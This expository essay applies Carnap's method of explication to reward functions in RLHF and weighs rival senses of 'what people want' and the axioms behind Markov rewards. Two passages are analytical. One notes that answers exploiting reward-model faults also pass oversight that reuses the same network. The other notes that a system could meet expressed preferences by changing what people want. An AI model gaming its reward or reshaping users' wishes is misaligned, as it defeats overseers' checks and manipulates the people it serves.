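# Formalising human values as reward functions: what a precise definition keeps, what it loses and when it changes the subject

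## What explication is and what a reward function is

A reward function assigns a number to what an AI system does, and training changes the system so that it earns higher numbers. Developers often use one to represent what people want from the system, which is far less definite. The standard way to build one for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the form that OpenAI set out in 2022 with its InstructGPT model.

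Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing answers. A rater reads a question, such as how to sleep better, and two answers written by a language model. One answer might be a single sentence about regular bedtimes and caffeine, and the other a page of lists with headings. The rater picks whichever seems better. Developers then fit a second neural network, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer on top, to many such choices from many raters. This network gives any question and answer a single score, which is higher for the kind of answer that raters chose. The language model then writes new answers, the network scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that the InstructGPT run used 33,000 questions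 to fit the scoring network and 31,000 for the final training against it. Developers have since added other stages, such as training on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, but RLHF is still the main method for training style and other qualities that are hard to define.

During the final training, the network's score replaces the rater's judgement, so nobody needs to read the answers. Measuring how often the network agrees with new raters is a useful test of whether the score can stand in for what people want. But it settles less than it seems to, because the training also relies on scores for answers that no rater has compared, and those answers come from a model that keeps changing in response to the scores.

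### Replacing a vague concept

Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), who worked on logic and the philosophy of science, called this kind of replacement explication. An explication replaces a vague concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum, which is meant to take its place for some purpose. In the case of the raters, "what people want" is the explicandum and the score is the explicatum. The classic account is in Carnap (1950), *O explikaci*, the Czech edition of the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability*.

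Before anyone proposes an exact concept, Carnap's method requires whoever wants the explication to make the explicandum clear enough to work with, using examples of what the word does and does not cover. It makes sense to offer "sodium chloride", for instance, only after someone has explained that by "salt" they mean the stuff in the kitchen and not the chemist's wider class of salts. The explicandum is clear enough when a listener can predict how the speaker would apply the word in most simple, ordinary cases. Carnap complained that philosophers constantly skip this step, asking "What is justice?" and going straight to an answer. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) adds that the clarification starts from a word, which may have several meanings, and ends with one concept, which the explicatum then replaces.

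Carnap then set four requirements on the explicatum.

- Similarity: in most cases where people have used the explicandum, they can use the explicatum instead. Considerable differences are acceptable.
- Exactness: explicit rules, for instance a definition, govern the use of the explicatum and connect it to a system of other concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the explicatum helps people to state many general truths, meaning empirical laws or, for a logical concept, theorems.
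- Simplicity: the explicatum is as simple as the other requirements permit.

All four are matters of degree, and they can conflict. Carnap's example is "fish", which once meant roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called "piscis": cold-blooded vertebrates that have gills throughout life. Carnap thought they could have defined an equally exact concept that included whales. (Österblom (2025), in *Broadening Explication*, doubts this, since some animals spend only part of their lives in the sea.) The zoologists preferred piscis because the animals it covers have far more in common, so more generalisations hold for all of them. Carnap held that discoveries about animals had given the zoologists a reason to change the rules of language, but that they had not corrected a mistake, since it was right to call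 a whale a fish under the old rules.

An explication is therefore never simply correct. When someone asks for the product of 3 and 5, the question and the answer are both exact, so the answer is right or wrong. An explicandum is inexact (otherwise nobody would need to explicate it), so the explicatum has nothing exact to match. Carnap, quoted by Österblom, concluded that asking whether an explication is right or wrong "makes no good sense". One can ask whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than a rival. For Brun, the answer depends on the role that people intend for the new concept, so an explicatum may be adequate for one theory and poor for another.

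*Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, concludes that several explicata of the same concept can coexist for different purposes. It also concludes, crediting the philosopher Howard Stein, that comparing them requires a language other than that of the explicata themselves. Likewise, in the raters' case, evidence that the score is a good stand-in for what people want has to come from somewhere other than the score itself, so a rise in a model's average score from 2.1 to 3.4 doesn't provide it.

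### Warmer and temperature

Carnap's most detailed example is the replacement of "warmer" with temperature. In the old sense of the word, one thing was warmer than another if it felt warmer on the skin.

The similarity requirement is that, in most cases, if one thing feels warmer than another, it also has the higher temperature. There are exceptions. A moderately heated room may feel warmer to someone coming in from the cold than it did when they came in from an overheated room, although the thermometer reads the same. Nobody concludes from this that temperature is a bad explicatum. Carnap also pointed out that the converse need not hold. Two things that feel equally warm often differ in temperature, because a thermometer registers differences too small for skin to detect.

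Brun distinguishes two kinds of exactness that people easily confuse. A concept can have rules that leave few borderline cases, and it can also draw fine distinctions, such as a difference of a tenth of a degree. Physicists can make temperature exact in both ways by defining it by the way a thermometer measures it.

Temperature does best on fruitfulness because it occurs in many laws. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) gives the ideal gas law as an example, which connects temperature with pressure and volume. Carnap warned that exact measurement alone does not make a concept fruitful. Psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, hoped to find laws linking it to other quantities, found none, and dropped it.

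As for simplicity, Carnap imagined a rival concept on which two things have the same temperature whenever they feel the same. It would be closer to the explicandum but would complicate both the measurements and the laws. He called such a concept possible though very inconvenient, but it may not be possible. In a row of bowls of water, each bowl can feel the same as its neighbour while the last feels plainly hotter than the first, and no assignment of single numbers to the bowls can match all of those judgments.

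Once people had thermometers, they began to use the word "warmer" differently. They now say, "I thought the room was warmer, but I was wrong," because they treat the explicatum, temperature, as correct when it conflicts with what they feel.

Developers can check the similarity of a network's scores by counting how often the higher score goes to the answer that a rater picked. The scores are exact in the sense that they draw fine distinctions, to as many decimal places as anyone likes, but the network's millions or billions of parameters are hardly a definition that connects the score to other concepts. The network is simple to use but very hard to describe. Fruitfulness is the difficult criterion, because there are no laws about scores comparable to the laws about temperature. Later writers count other benefits too. Österblom quotes Brun's suggestion that an explication may also be justified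 as an effective means of deciding practical problems. If a reward function is fruitful, it is mostly in this way, because training on it produces models that people find more useful.

That benefit is real, but it does not justify trusting the score over people's own judgments, as we trust a thermometer over our sense of warmth. Hardly anyone would say "I thought I preferred the short answer, but the score shows that I was wrong." Physicists had grounds for trusting the thermometer because the laws of temperature hold whatever anyone feels. Fitting a network to raters' picks provides no comparable support independent of those picks. So when raters see no difference between two answers that the network scores 1.31 and 1.34, the gap may be a finer measurement of something real or it may be noise, and the training algorithm will act on it either way.

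### What the replacement is for

Pinder distinguishes partial from full explication by how far the new concept replaces the old one. In a partial explication, a theorist introduces the new concept but keeps using the old one alongside it. In a full explication, the theorist also stops using the old one for the purpose at hand. A physicist who has fully explicated "warmer" no longer uses it when theorising about pressure and volume, but may still say at dinner that the potatoes are warmer than the carrots.

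Pinder uses "planet" to illustrate a good reason to explicate fully. Astronomers had found Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, and could not use the old concept to decide whether it was a tenth planet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* quotes the definition the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2006: a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Neither Eris nor Pluto meets this definition, and astronomers gave up the old concept. Pinder holds that without a reason of that kind, a theorist may explicate fully or partially.

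In the final stage of RLHF, the score fully replaces the old concept, because the algorithm uses only the score. Across a whole project the replacement may well be partial, since developers who also read samples of the answers and ask people about them in ordinary words are still using the old concept.

A separate choice is whether similarity or fruitfulness gives way when the two conflict. Pinder uses the philosopher Jonah Schupbach's distinction between Carnapian and Oppenheimian explication. Carnapian explication puts fruitfulness first, so the new concept should resemble the old one as far as fruitfulness allows. Oppenheimian explication puts similarity first, because its aim is to clarify the concept people already have. The name comes from a 1952 paper in which John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim tried to clarify the intuitive idea of how strongly facts support a theory. An explicatum very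 different from that idea may be an excellent concept, but people won't learn much about factual support from it.

Carnap may not have been a Carnapian in this sense. Österblom points out that Carnap once called greater precision the "only essential requirement", and rejects the reading that exactness matters only as a means to fruitfulness. The distinction is useful whatever Carnap thought, because people build reward functions for both aims, and one network can easily end up serving both. A developer who wants a better assistant can accept scores that depart from raters' picks, as long as the resulting model is better to use. An auditor checking whether a model does what people want cannot accept departures so readily, since each one makes the score less informative about what is being audited.

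### Policies, rewards and utilities

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning from which these functions come, describes an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. A policy is the rule it follows: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. A reward function r gives a number to each step, depending on the state and the action. The agent's aim is the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards,

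r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; with γ = 1 all steps count equally.

Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise. Suppose the room starts at 65°F, gains 4° in each step with the heater on and loses half a degree in each step with it off, and that the reward depends on the temperature at the end of each step. We can then compare two policies by the sum of their rewards.

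| Policy | After step 1 | After step 2 | Sum, γ = 1 | Sum, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on below 70°F | 69°F, reward 1 | 73°F, reward 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |
| Heater on below 68°F | 69°F, reward 1 | 68.5°F, reward 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 |

The policy that seems natural for a target of 70°F overshoots, and a policy with the lower threshold earns more reward. This reward function is an explicatum for something like "a comfortable room". It treats 68.5°F and 71.9°F as equally good and 72.1°F as worthless, but no occupant would.

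A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes rather than steps. It represents a person's preferences among lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If the person prefers one lottery to another, the preferred one must have the higher expected utility. Suppose someone likes a seaside holiday best and staying at home least, and would rather have a guaranteed week in the mountains than a coin toss between the seaside and home. If the seaside gets 10 and home gets 0, the coin toss has an expected utility of 5, so the mountains must get more than 5. Such a function exists only if the person's preferences obey certain axioms.

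A reward model is a neural network that developers train on human or AI judgments to output a reward. Lambert stresses that in RLHF developers create the reward and can change it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it is a fixed part of the environment. The standard RLHF setting is also simpler. Each episode consists of one question and one whole answer, without discounting, so the sum of rewards has a single term.

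With only one term, the score serves as both a reward and a utility. Training maximises the average score, so the score has to rank gambles between answers as well as single answers. If a model gives an answer scoring 5 half the time and an answer scoring 0 the other half, its average is 2.5, and training will favour it over a model whose answers always score 2. But the raters only chose between definite answers, never between gambles like these. Whether the sizes of the scores can also represent preferences between gambles depends on how developers fit the network.

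Reward models have two main uses. The first is training, where the score is used to change the model. Lambert calls the score in this role "at best a proxy objective", meaning a measurable substitute for what people care about. The second is evaluating what a model has already produced. Developers use the score to filter training data and to choose the best of several candidate answers, and someone overseeing a system could use it to decide which of many thousands of answers a person should read. If developers and overseers use the same network for both purposes, oversight is weaker than it appears, because answers that exploit a fault in the network during training will also score well when they are checked.

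In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap that using an exact scientific concept to answer a philosophical problem about an everyday one is "to change the subject" (quoted in Pinder). The same worry applies to reward functions, because a high score may settle a precise question about the function but leave open whether the system does what people want.

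## Deciding what is meant by "what people want"

Carnap's method requires people to clarify a vague concept before they replace it, and sometimes they find that they have more than one. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, give Carnap's work on probability as an example. Carnap separated two meanings of the word: how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, and how often something happens in the long run. A detective who thinks the butler probably did it is weighing evidence, since this murder happened only once. A casino owner who says red comes up slightly less than half the time is talking about frequency. Each of these explicanda needs its own explicatum.

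"What people want" is ambiguous. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares three well-known statements of what AI should serve. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about the purpose we "really desire". The Asilomar AI Principles, a later declaration about AI research, refer to human values, and the machine-learning researcher Jan Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 about the user's intentions. People can intend something they don't desire, or desire something that goes against their values, so a system that serves one of the three may fail another.

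### The candidates

People can say what they want. Gabriel divides these stated preferences into instructions, which a system follows to the letter, and expressed intentions, which are what the speaker meant. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got what he asked for, but not what he meant. A rater's choice between two answers is also a stated preference. People can state preferences about situations they have never been in, but they may be misinformed or ask for something harmful.

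Economists have often preferred to study revealed preferences, which an observer infers from the choices people actually make. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that look for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour, also relies on revealed preferences. Gabriel grants that evidence of choices is easy to get but raises several objections. Many different reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. Choices provide little evidence of what people want in emergencies, because people rarely face them. People also choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or an extreme preference for the present over the future, and someone who has always had little may have learned not to want more. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes "an emerging consensus" that revealed preferences are not enough.

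An informed preference is what a person would want if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines someone who values smoking only because they believe, falsely, that it barely affects their health. An assistant would help this person smoke if it served their actual preference, but not if it served their informed one. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which preference it should serve. Nobody can observe informed preferences, so developers need a theory of which choices are mistakes. Gabriel, following the philosopher David Hume, adds that a perfectly informed and logical person may still want to hurt themselves or others.

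In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin examines the brain's own reward signals as a target. He describes a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat some experiences as good or bad for the purpose of learning. Food and some kinds of company are rewarding in this sense, whereas people have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends. The reward function is appealing because it would describe a person's most fundamental values. Butlin tests it by asking whether a life that scored highly would be good for the person living it. Such a life would have plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It would also include knowledge and skill if, as some psychologists think, progress in learning is itself rewarding. But if the brain generates its own reward signals, a person might get a high-scoring life from an electrode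 in the brain. Humans may also have several reward functions, or none, because the brain seems to use more than one system for learning what is valuable.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) starts from the same theory of learning but looks at what people learn from rewards. It suggests that human values are concepts covering situations in which people have received rewards, and that people come to value those situations for their own sake. The pleasant or unpleasant feelings that go with a concept may be how the brain stores its value. As a preliminary conjecture, Sotala therefore gives more weight to liking something than to wanting it, since the two have separate mechanisms in the brain and a person can crave what they don't enjoy.

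Another view is that what people want lies in their reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses "values" for the concepts with which people evaluate things, such as honesty, health and beauty. Philosophers call such concepts thick because they describe a thing as well as judging it, whereas "preferable" is thin because it only ranks one thing above another. In the paper's model, a person evaluates the options under each concept, weighs the evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then chooses. An observer who knows only the choice misses most of what the person cares about.

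The remaining candidates do not depend only on the person's own attitudes. A person's interests are what is good for them, such as health, security and friendship, whether or not they want it. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about interests than about which goals are rational, but points out that an act such as stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong. Gabriel therefore prefers shared principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, and that can combine a user's directions with limits on harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone affected negotiate norms for particular roles, such as that of an assistant. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preferences as the target but argues that negotiation is risky, because the negotiators may hold harmful values, which the procedure would then endorse. It calls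 instead for a fixed set of minimum properties that every system must have, with plenty of room for disagreement beyond them.

### Monday and Friday

Suppose on Monday someone asks an AI assistant to block a betting site on their phone. They are saving for a flat and lost £300 on the site at the weekend. On Friday evening, just before a football match, they ask the assistant to unblock it but don't say why. They have bet on most Fridays in the past.

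| Candidate | What matters in this case | What to do on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Choices actually made | They usually bet on Fridays when they can | Unblock |
| Stated preferences | The latest request | Unblock |
| Informed preferences | What they would ask for with the odds and their losses clearly in view | Keep the block, if they would then regret betting |
| The brain's reward signals | The excitement of betting against the distress of losing | Unclear; unblock if the excitement is greater |
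| Values as reasons | Saving for the flat against enjoying the match | Keep the block, unless Friday's request has a reason as good as Monday's |
| Interests | Money, health, relationships | Keep the block |
| Norms for an assistant | Respect for both the person's values and their freedom to decide | Remind them of Monday's reason, then probably let them decide |

The candidates that are easiest to observe are less definite than they look in the table. Monday's request was also a stated preference, so the person's statements conflict, and someone has to add a rule for choosing between them, such as that the latest request counts. Asking for a block is also a choice, and it reveals a preference for not being able to bet.

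Which request deserves more weight depends partly on why the person made each one. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), a paper on choices about personal data, distinguishes temptation from uncertainty. People will pay to bind themselves if they foresee temptation, and to keep their options open if they expect to learn something new. If the person asked for the block because they expected to be tempted on Friday, Friday's request is the one they wanted the assistant to resist. If they were unsure on Monday whether they had a problem, and have since set themselves a firm spending limit, unblocking may be reasonable. An assistant could find out which applies by offering a choice on Monday between a block that they can lift at any time and one that lasts a month. Someone who picks the month is probably worried about temptation.

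This assumes that the person has a settled preference for the assistant to discover. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues instead that people have preferences at several time horizons at once and form them partly through interaction. On this view, the wish to save and the wish to bet tonight are both real, and the assistant's question on Monday may affect which one prevails. A system that aims only to satisfy the preferences people express could then succeed by changing what they want.

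### Preferences and the reasons behind them

In much of the work on aligning AI, researchers equate what people want with their preferences, often without discussing the alternatives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this the preferentist approach and divide it into four claims.

- People act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
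- To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible.
- It is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute all four. They argue that preferences are not basic, because people form them from reasons and values. Expected utility theory covers how to pursue preferences consistently but not which ones are acceptable, so someone who consistently enjoys humiliating a colleague meets its standard. They also object that some values may be impossible to compare and that preferences change over time.

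Their conclusion is more moderate than this suggests. They accept reward functions for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how much quality they would give up for a lower price. They also argue that developers misdescribe RLHF. Raters usually judge how well an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is harmful, rather than report which answer they would personally like to receive. Someone bored by football can still recognise a good explanation of the offside rule. If that is right, raters' picks are evidence about a standard for assistants, and the concept being formalised was never quite "what people want".

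De Font-Reaulx objects more specifically to utility functions, using the example of Miriam, who wants a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid flu. The value of an outcome to someone is the value it has in itself plus the difference it makes to other things they care about:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

Here V(o) is the total value of the outcome o, r(o) is its value in itself, and each Impact term is how much o changes the expected value from another outcome x. Suppose Miriam values flu at −100 and no flu at 0, places no value on vaccination in itself, and thinks it cuts her risk of flu from 10% to 2%. Her expected value is −2 with the vaccine and −10 without it, so the vaccine is worth 8 to her.

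If Miriam learns that the flu vaccine doesn't work against this winter's strain, the value of being vaccinated should fall to 0, but a utility function that simply assigns it 8 doesn't show that this value depends on flu. Reasons also help people predict preferences they have never observed. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, without having met the cousin, because a scorpion threatens things nearly everyone cares about.

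De Font-Reaulx also accuses researchers of confusing reward with value. In reinforcement learning, reward is how good an experience is at the time, and value is the total reward a person or machine can expect to follow from a situation. The flu vaccine has value for Miriam although the injection itself isn't rewarding. A program that uses inverse reinforcement learning might wrongly infer from her vaccination that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would then have no grounds for suggesting other ways to avoid flu, such as washing her hands. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find the same confusion more widely, with researchers using "reward" to mean what is desirable in itself, a signal in the brain, a step towards something else or a goal. In RLHF, too, developers call the score a reward, but a rater who prefers the answer recommending a vaccine is usually thinking about its likely consequences,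 and so is judging value.

A good defence of utility functions is that economists use them to summarise preferences, and a summary need not include the reasons behind those preferences. De Font-Reaulx accepts that a utility function in economics is only a ranking in numerical form, and Sotala counts it as a strength that economists can model behaviour without knowing people's reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adds that a reward function can represent any of the targets on Gabriel's list, depending on how developers learn it. However, it may not be the best form for norms, and it may have to take account of the whole history.

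The reply works even better if the utility function covers complete outcomes. If Miriam's utility is −100 for every outcome in which she has flu and 0 for every other outcome, whether or not she is vaccinated, then she clearly cares about vaccination only as a means of avoiding flu. Anyone who also knows her beliefs about the vaccine can calculate that vaccination is worth 8 to her, and can recalculate its value when those beliefs change. The structure disappears only when someone combines her beliefs and her utilities in a single number for each option. RLHF does this, because its score for an answer about vaccines mixes what raters care about with what they believe about vaccines, and nobody can separate the two by looking at the score.

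### What alignment papers assume

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to find out how often researchers say which sense they mean. They started with four influential papers, including the one on InstructGPT, and used an academic search engine to find 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They ranked these by number of citations, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Five of the review's authors acted as annotators. Two of them read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, including whether it defined values, whether it treated them as measurable, and whether it took them to be preferences or principles.

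The table gives some of the results, along with the share of papers on which the two annotators agreed and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect.

| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
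| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Does not say whose values | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85%, but the figures they list for individual questions average about 70%. Kappa can be low when nearly every paper gets the same answer, so 0.37 is less damaging to the result on utility maximisation than it looks. For whether papers treat values as static, agreement and kappa are both poor, and the 53% means little. The 79% falls between these two results in reliability. The annotators disagreed on a quarter of the papers, perhaps because it is hard to say when a passing remark counts as a description.

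How they chose the papers matters more. All four starting papers concern learning from human feedback, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences and maximise a score. Smart and colleagues say the figure for utility maximisation is unsurprising, because maximisation is part of RLHF. If they had started from Gabriel's article, they might have found far more about principles. Their results are good evidence about research that builds on RLHF, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole. The number of papers that left values undefined is still striking, because the review kept only papers in which values were a central concern.

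Some authors deliberately left the question open. The InstructGPT paper, quoted by Smart and colleagues, has a clear but modest explicandum. It states that the method fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the company's raters and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense.

### Whether the definitions coincide

Leaving a concept undefined would do little harm if every reasonable definition of it were equivalent. This happened with computability, the idea of what someone can work out by following fixed rules. In the 1930s Alan Turing defined it with an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, Alonzo Church with a notation for functions, and others with equations. Mathematicians then proved that these definitions cover the same functions. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied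 Statistics*, call this a convergence argument. If separate attempts to formalise an idea turn out to be equivalent, they have probably captured it. Their example of the opposite, divergence, is a set of methods for finding which features of an input were important to a model's prediction. These methods give very different answers, so they cannot all be formalising the same idea.

Even computability needed clarifying. In *Explication as a Three-Step Procedure*, De Benedetto (2021) traces one informal version of it to Turing and another to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, and argues that explication needs an extra step to show the difference between them. With computability, people could clarify the idea in different ways and still reach the same functions.

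Feasible computation, meaning what a computer can work out in a reasonable time, has been harder to define. Computer scientists usually identify it with P, the class of problems that can be solved in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For an input of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. Rival classes include BPP, which allows the computer to toss coins and occasionally make mistakes, and BQP, which allows it to use quantum effects. Nobody has proved whether either is the same as P. Ladha and colleagues argue that a conclusive case for P would have to settle such questions, so philosophical argument alone is unlikely to provide one. What counts as feasible also depends on the purpose. In property testing, which looks for very fast checks on large inputs, specialists regard even reading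 the whole input as infeasible.

Definitions of "what people want" can disagree about even an ordinary request to unblock a website, so they clearly aren't equivalent, as the definitions of computability are. The best definition depends on the purpose, as it does for feasible computation. But "what people want" is harder to settle, because P and BPP, two definitions of feasible computation, may still turn out to be the same class, as most computer scientists expect, while no proof will show that a person's latest request always matches their interests.

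Whether the candidates would coincide for a sufficiently informed and reasonable person, so that the disagreements only reflect human error, depends on what being reasonable involves. If Hume was right that reason does not choose our goals, a perfectly reasonable gambler might know the odds, remember every loss and still want to bet, even though betting is against their interests. Gabriel notes that other philosophers, including Immanuel Kant and Derek Parfit, held that reason also requires worthwhile goals. Informed preferences and interests would then be much closer, but people would have to agree on which goals are worthwhile, and they disagree about this at least as much as about what the assistant should do on Friday.

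The aim of "AI alignment" is no more settled. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three ideals under that name: systems that do their tasks reliably, systems that do not worsen society, and systems that do not take control from people. These can conflict. Reducing a model's false statements makes it more reliable but also more capable, and someone worried about AI taking control may object to that without further safeguards.

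For many everyday tasks, it hardly matters which sense of "what people want" developers choose. Someone who asks for the next train to Leeds is probably saying what they want, would want the same if better informed, and would benefit from getting it. The choice matters a great deal for a tool that blocks betting sites. If one team fits the tool's reward function to Friday's requests and another fits it to Monday's, their assistants will do opposite things, yet both teams could report excellent agreement with what people want.

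## Choosing the mathematical form, and what each form leaves out

Suppose the developers of a tool that blocks betting sites decide that Monday's request is the one that counts. They still need a mathematical form for it. The usual choice is one number for each step, added up over time, and its best-known defence is the reward hypothesis. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. (Others have since made the much stronger claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence.)

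*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) replaces the vague phrase "goals and purposes" with a definition precise enough to use in proofs. It defines a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of an agent's observations and actions. One policy serves the goal better than another if the lottery it produces is preferred for all histories beyond some length. The reward hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for every such preference, some reward function and discount rank all policies in the same order. This is false in general, but true for preferences that obey five axioms.

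### Four axioms and a fifth

Four of the axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. A person might like the seaside best, then the mountains, then staying at home.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent. They cannot simply have no view.
- Transitivity: if they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
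- Independence: if they prefer the seaside to the mountains, they also prefer a 30% chance of the seaside to a 30% chance of the mountains, as long as the other 70% is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: there is some probability at which a gamble between the seaside and home is exactly as good as the mountains.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences obey these axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the person does. Continuity makes it possible to assign the numbers. If the seaside gets 10 and home gets 0, and the person is indifferent between the mountains and a gamble with a 70% chance of the seaside and a 30% chance of home, the mountains get 7. Independence ensures that 7 is still the right value when the mountains are one prize in a larger gamble.

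The theorem, applied to histories, gives each whole history a utility. We can then define the reward for a step as how much it raises the utility of the history so far, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. So the four axioms are enough for the reward hypothesis if the reward can depend on everything that has happened. But Bowling and colleagues point out that calculating such a reward may require a complete memory of the past. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, needs a fifth axiom.

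They call it temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for a step t followed by the history A. The axiom requires the preference for t·A over t·B to be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B, where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that belongs to the step. We can express this without assuming any numbers for strength of preference, by using indifference (~) between two lotteries:

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

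When γ(t) = 1, these are two coin tosses. Let t be an hour in a queue, A a concert and B a film. The first toss gives the queue and then the concert on heads, or the film without a queue on tails. The second gives the queue and then the film on heads, or the concert without a queue on tails. Both tosses give an even chance of queueing, of the concert and of the film, so the axiom requires indifference between them. Someone who thinks that queueing would ruin the concert but not the film violates the axiom.

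The reward function follows in a few lines. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, let A be any history h, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t on its own. By the utility theorem, the two sides of the indifference have equal expected utility. Multiplying both by 1+γ(t) gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

So the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this equation repeatedly gives the familiar discounted sum, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so a Markov reward can express a preference if and only if the preference obeys all five axioms.

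The theorem does not show that people's goals obey the axioms. Psychologists have found many cases in which people's choices violate utility theory, and Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is different from how they behave in pursuing it. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it does little to help developers who fit a reward function to raters' choices, because those choices are behaviour.

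Treating goals as preferences over histories also leaves out some things people care about. Two policies that differ only in a situation that never arises produce the same histories, so no goal of this kind can favour one over the other. Yet someone checking an AI system may care a great deal about what it would do in an emergency, even if there has never been one. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that expressing a goal as a Markov reward forces it to obey the five axioms, whether or not they suit it, and that preferences are only one language for describing goals.

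### Treating both groups alike

Some simple aims violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a council's AI assistant receives questions in English and Welsh, and can give a brief or a long answer to each. The council is equally happy with brief answers for everyone or long answers for everyone, but rejects the two policies that treat the languages differently.

Let e and w be the shares of questions in English and Welsh, and assume that the assistant's answers don't affect them. If r(E, x) is the reward for an answer of length x to a question in English, and r(W, y) the reward for one of length y in Welsh, then a policy's average reward is

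V(x, y) = e·r(E, x) + w·r(W, y)

Adding up the values of the two acceptable policies gives

V(brief, brief) + V(long, long) = e[r(E, brief) + r(E, long)] + w[r(W, brief) + r(W, long)]

The values of the two acceptable policies, V(brief, brief) and V(long, long), add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, V(brief, long) and V(long, brief), because each pair contains the same four rewards with the same weights. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, their total would have to be higher, so no Markov reward can rank them that way.

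Here is one attempt, with equal numbers of questions in each language.

| Policy | Reward in English | Reward in Welsh | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief for both | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Long for both | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Brief in English, long in Welsh | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Long in English, brief in Welsh | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The council could avoid unequal treatment by rewarding long answers in both languages. But then brief answers for everyone, which it considers acceptable, would rank below both unfair policies.

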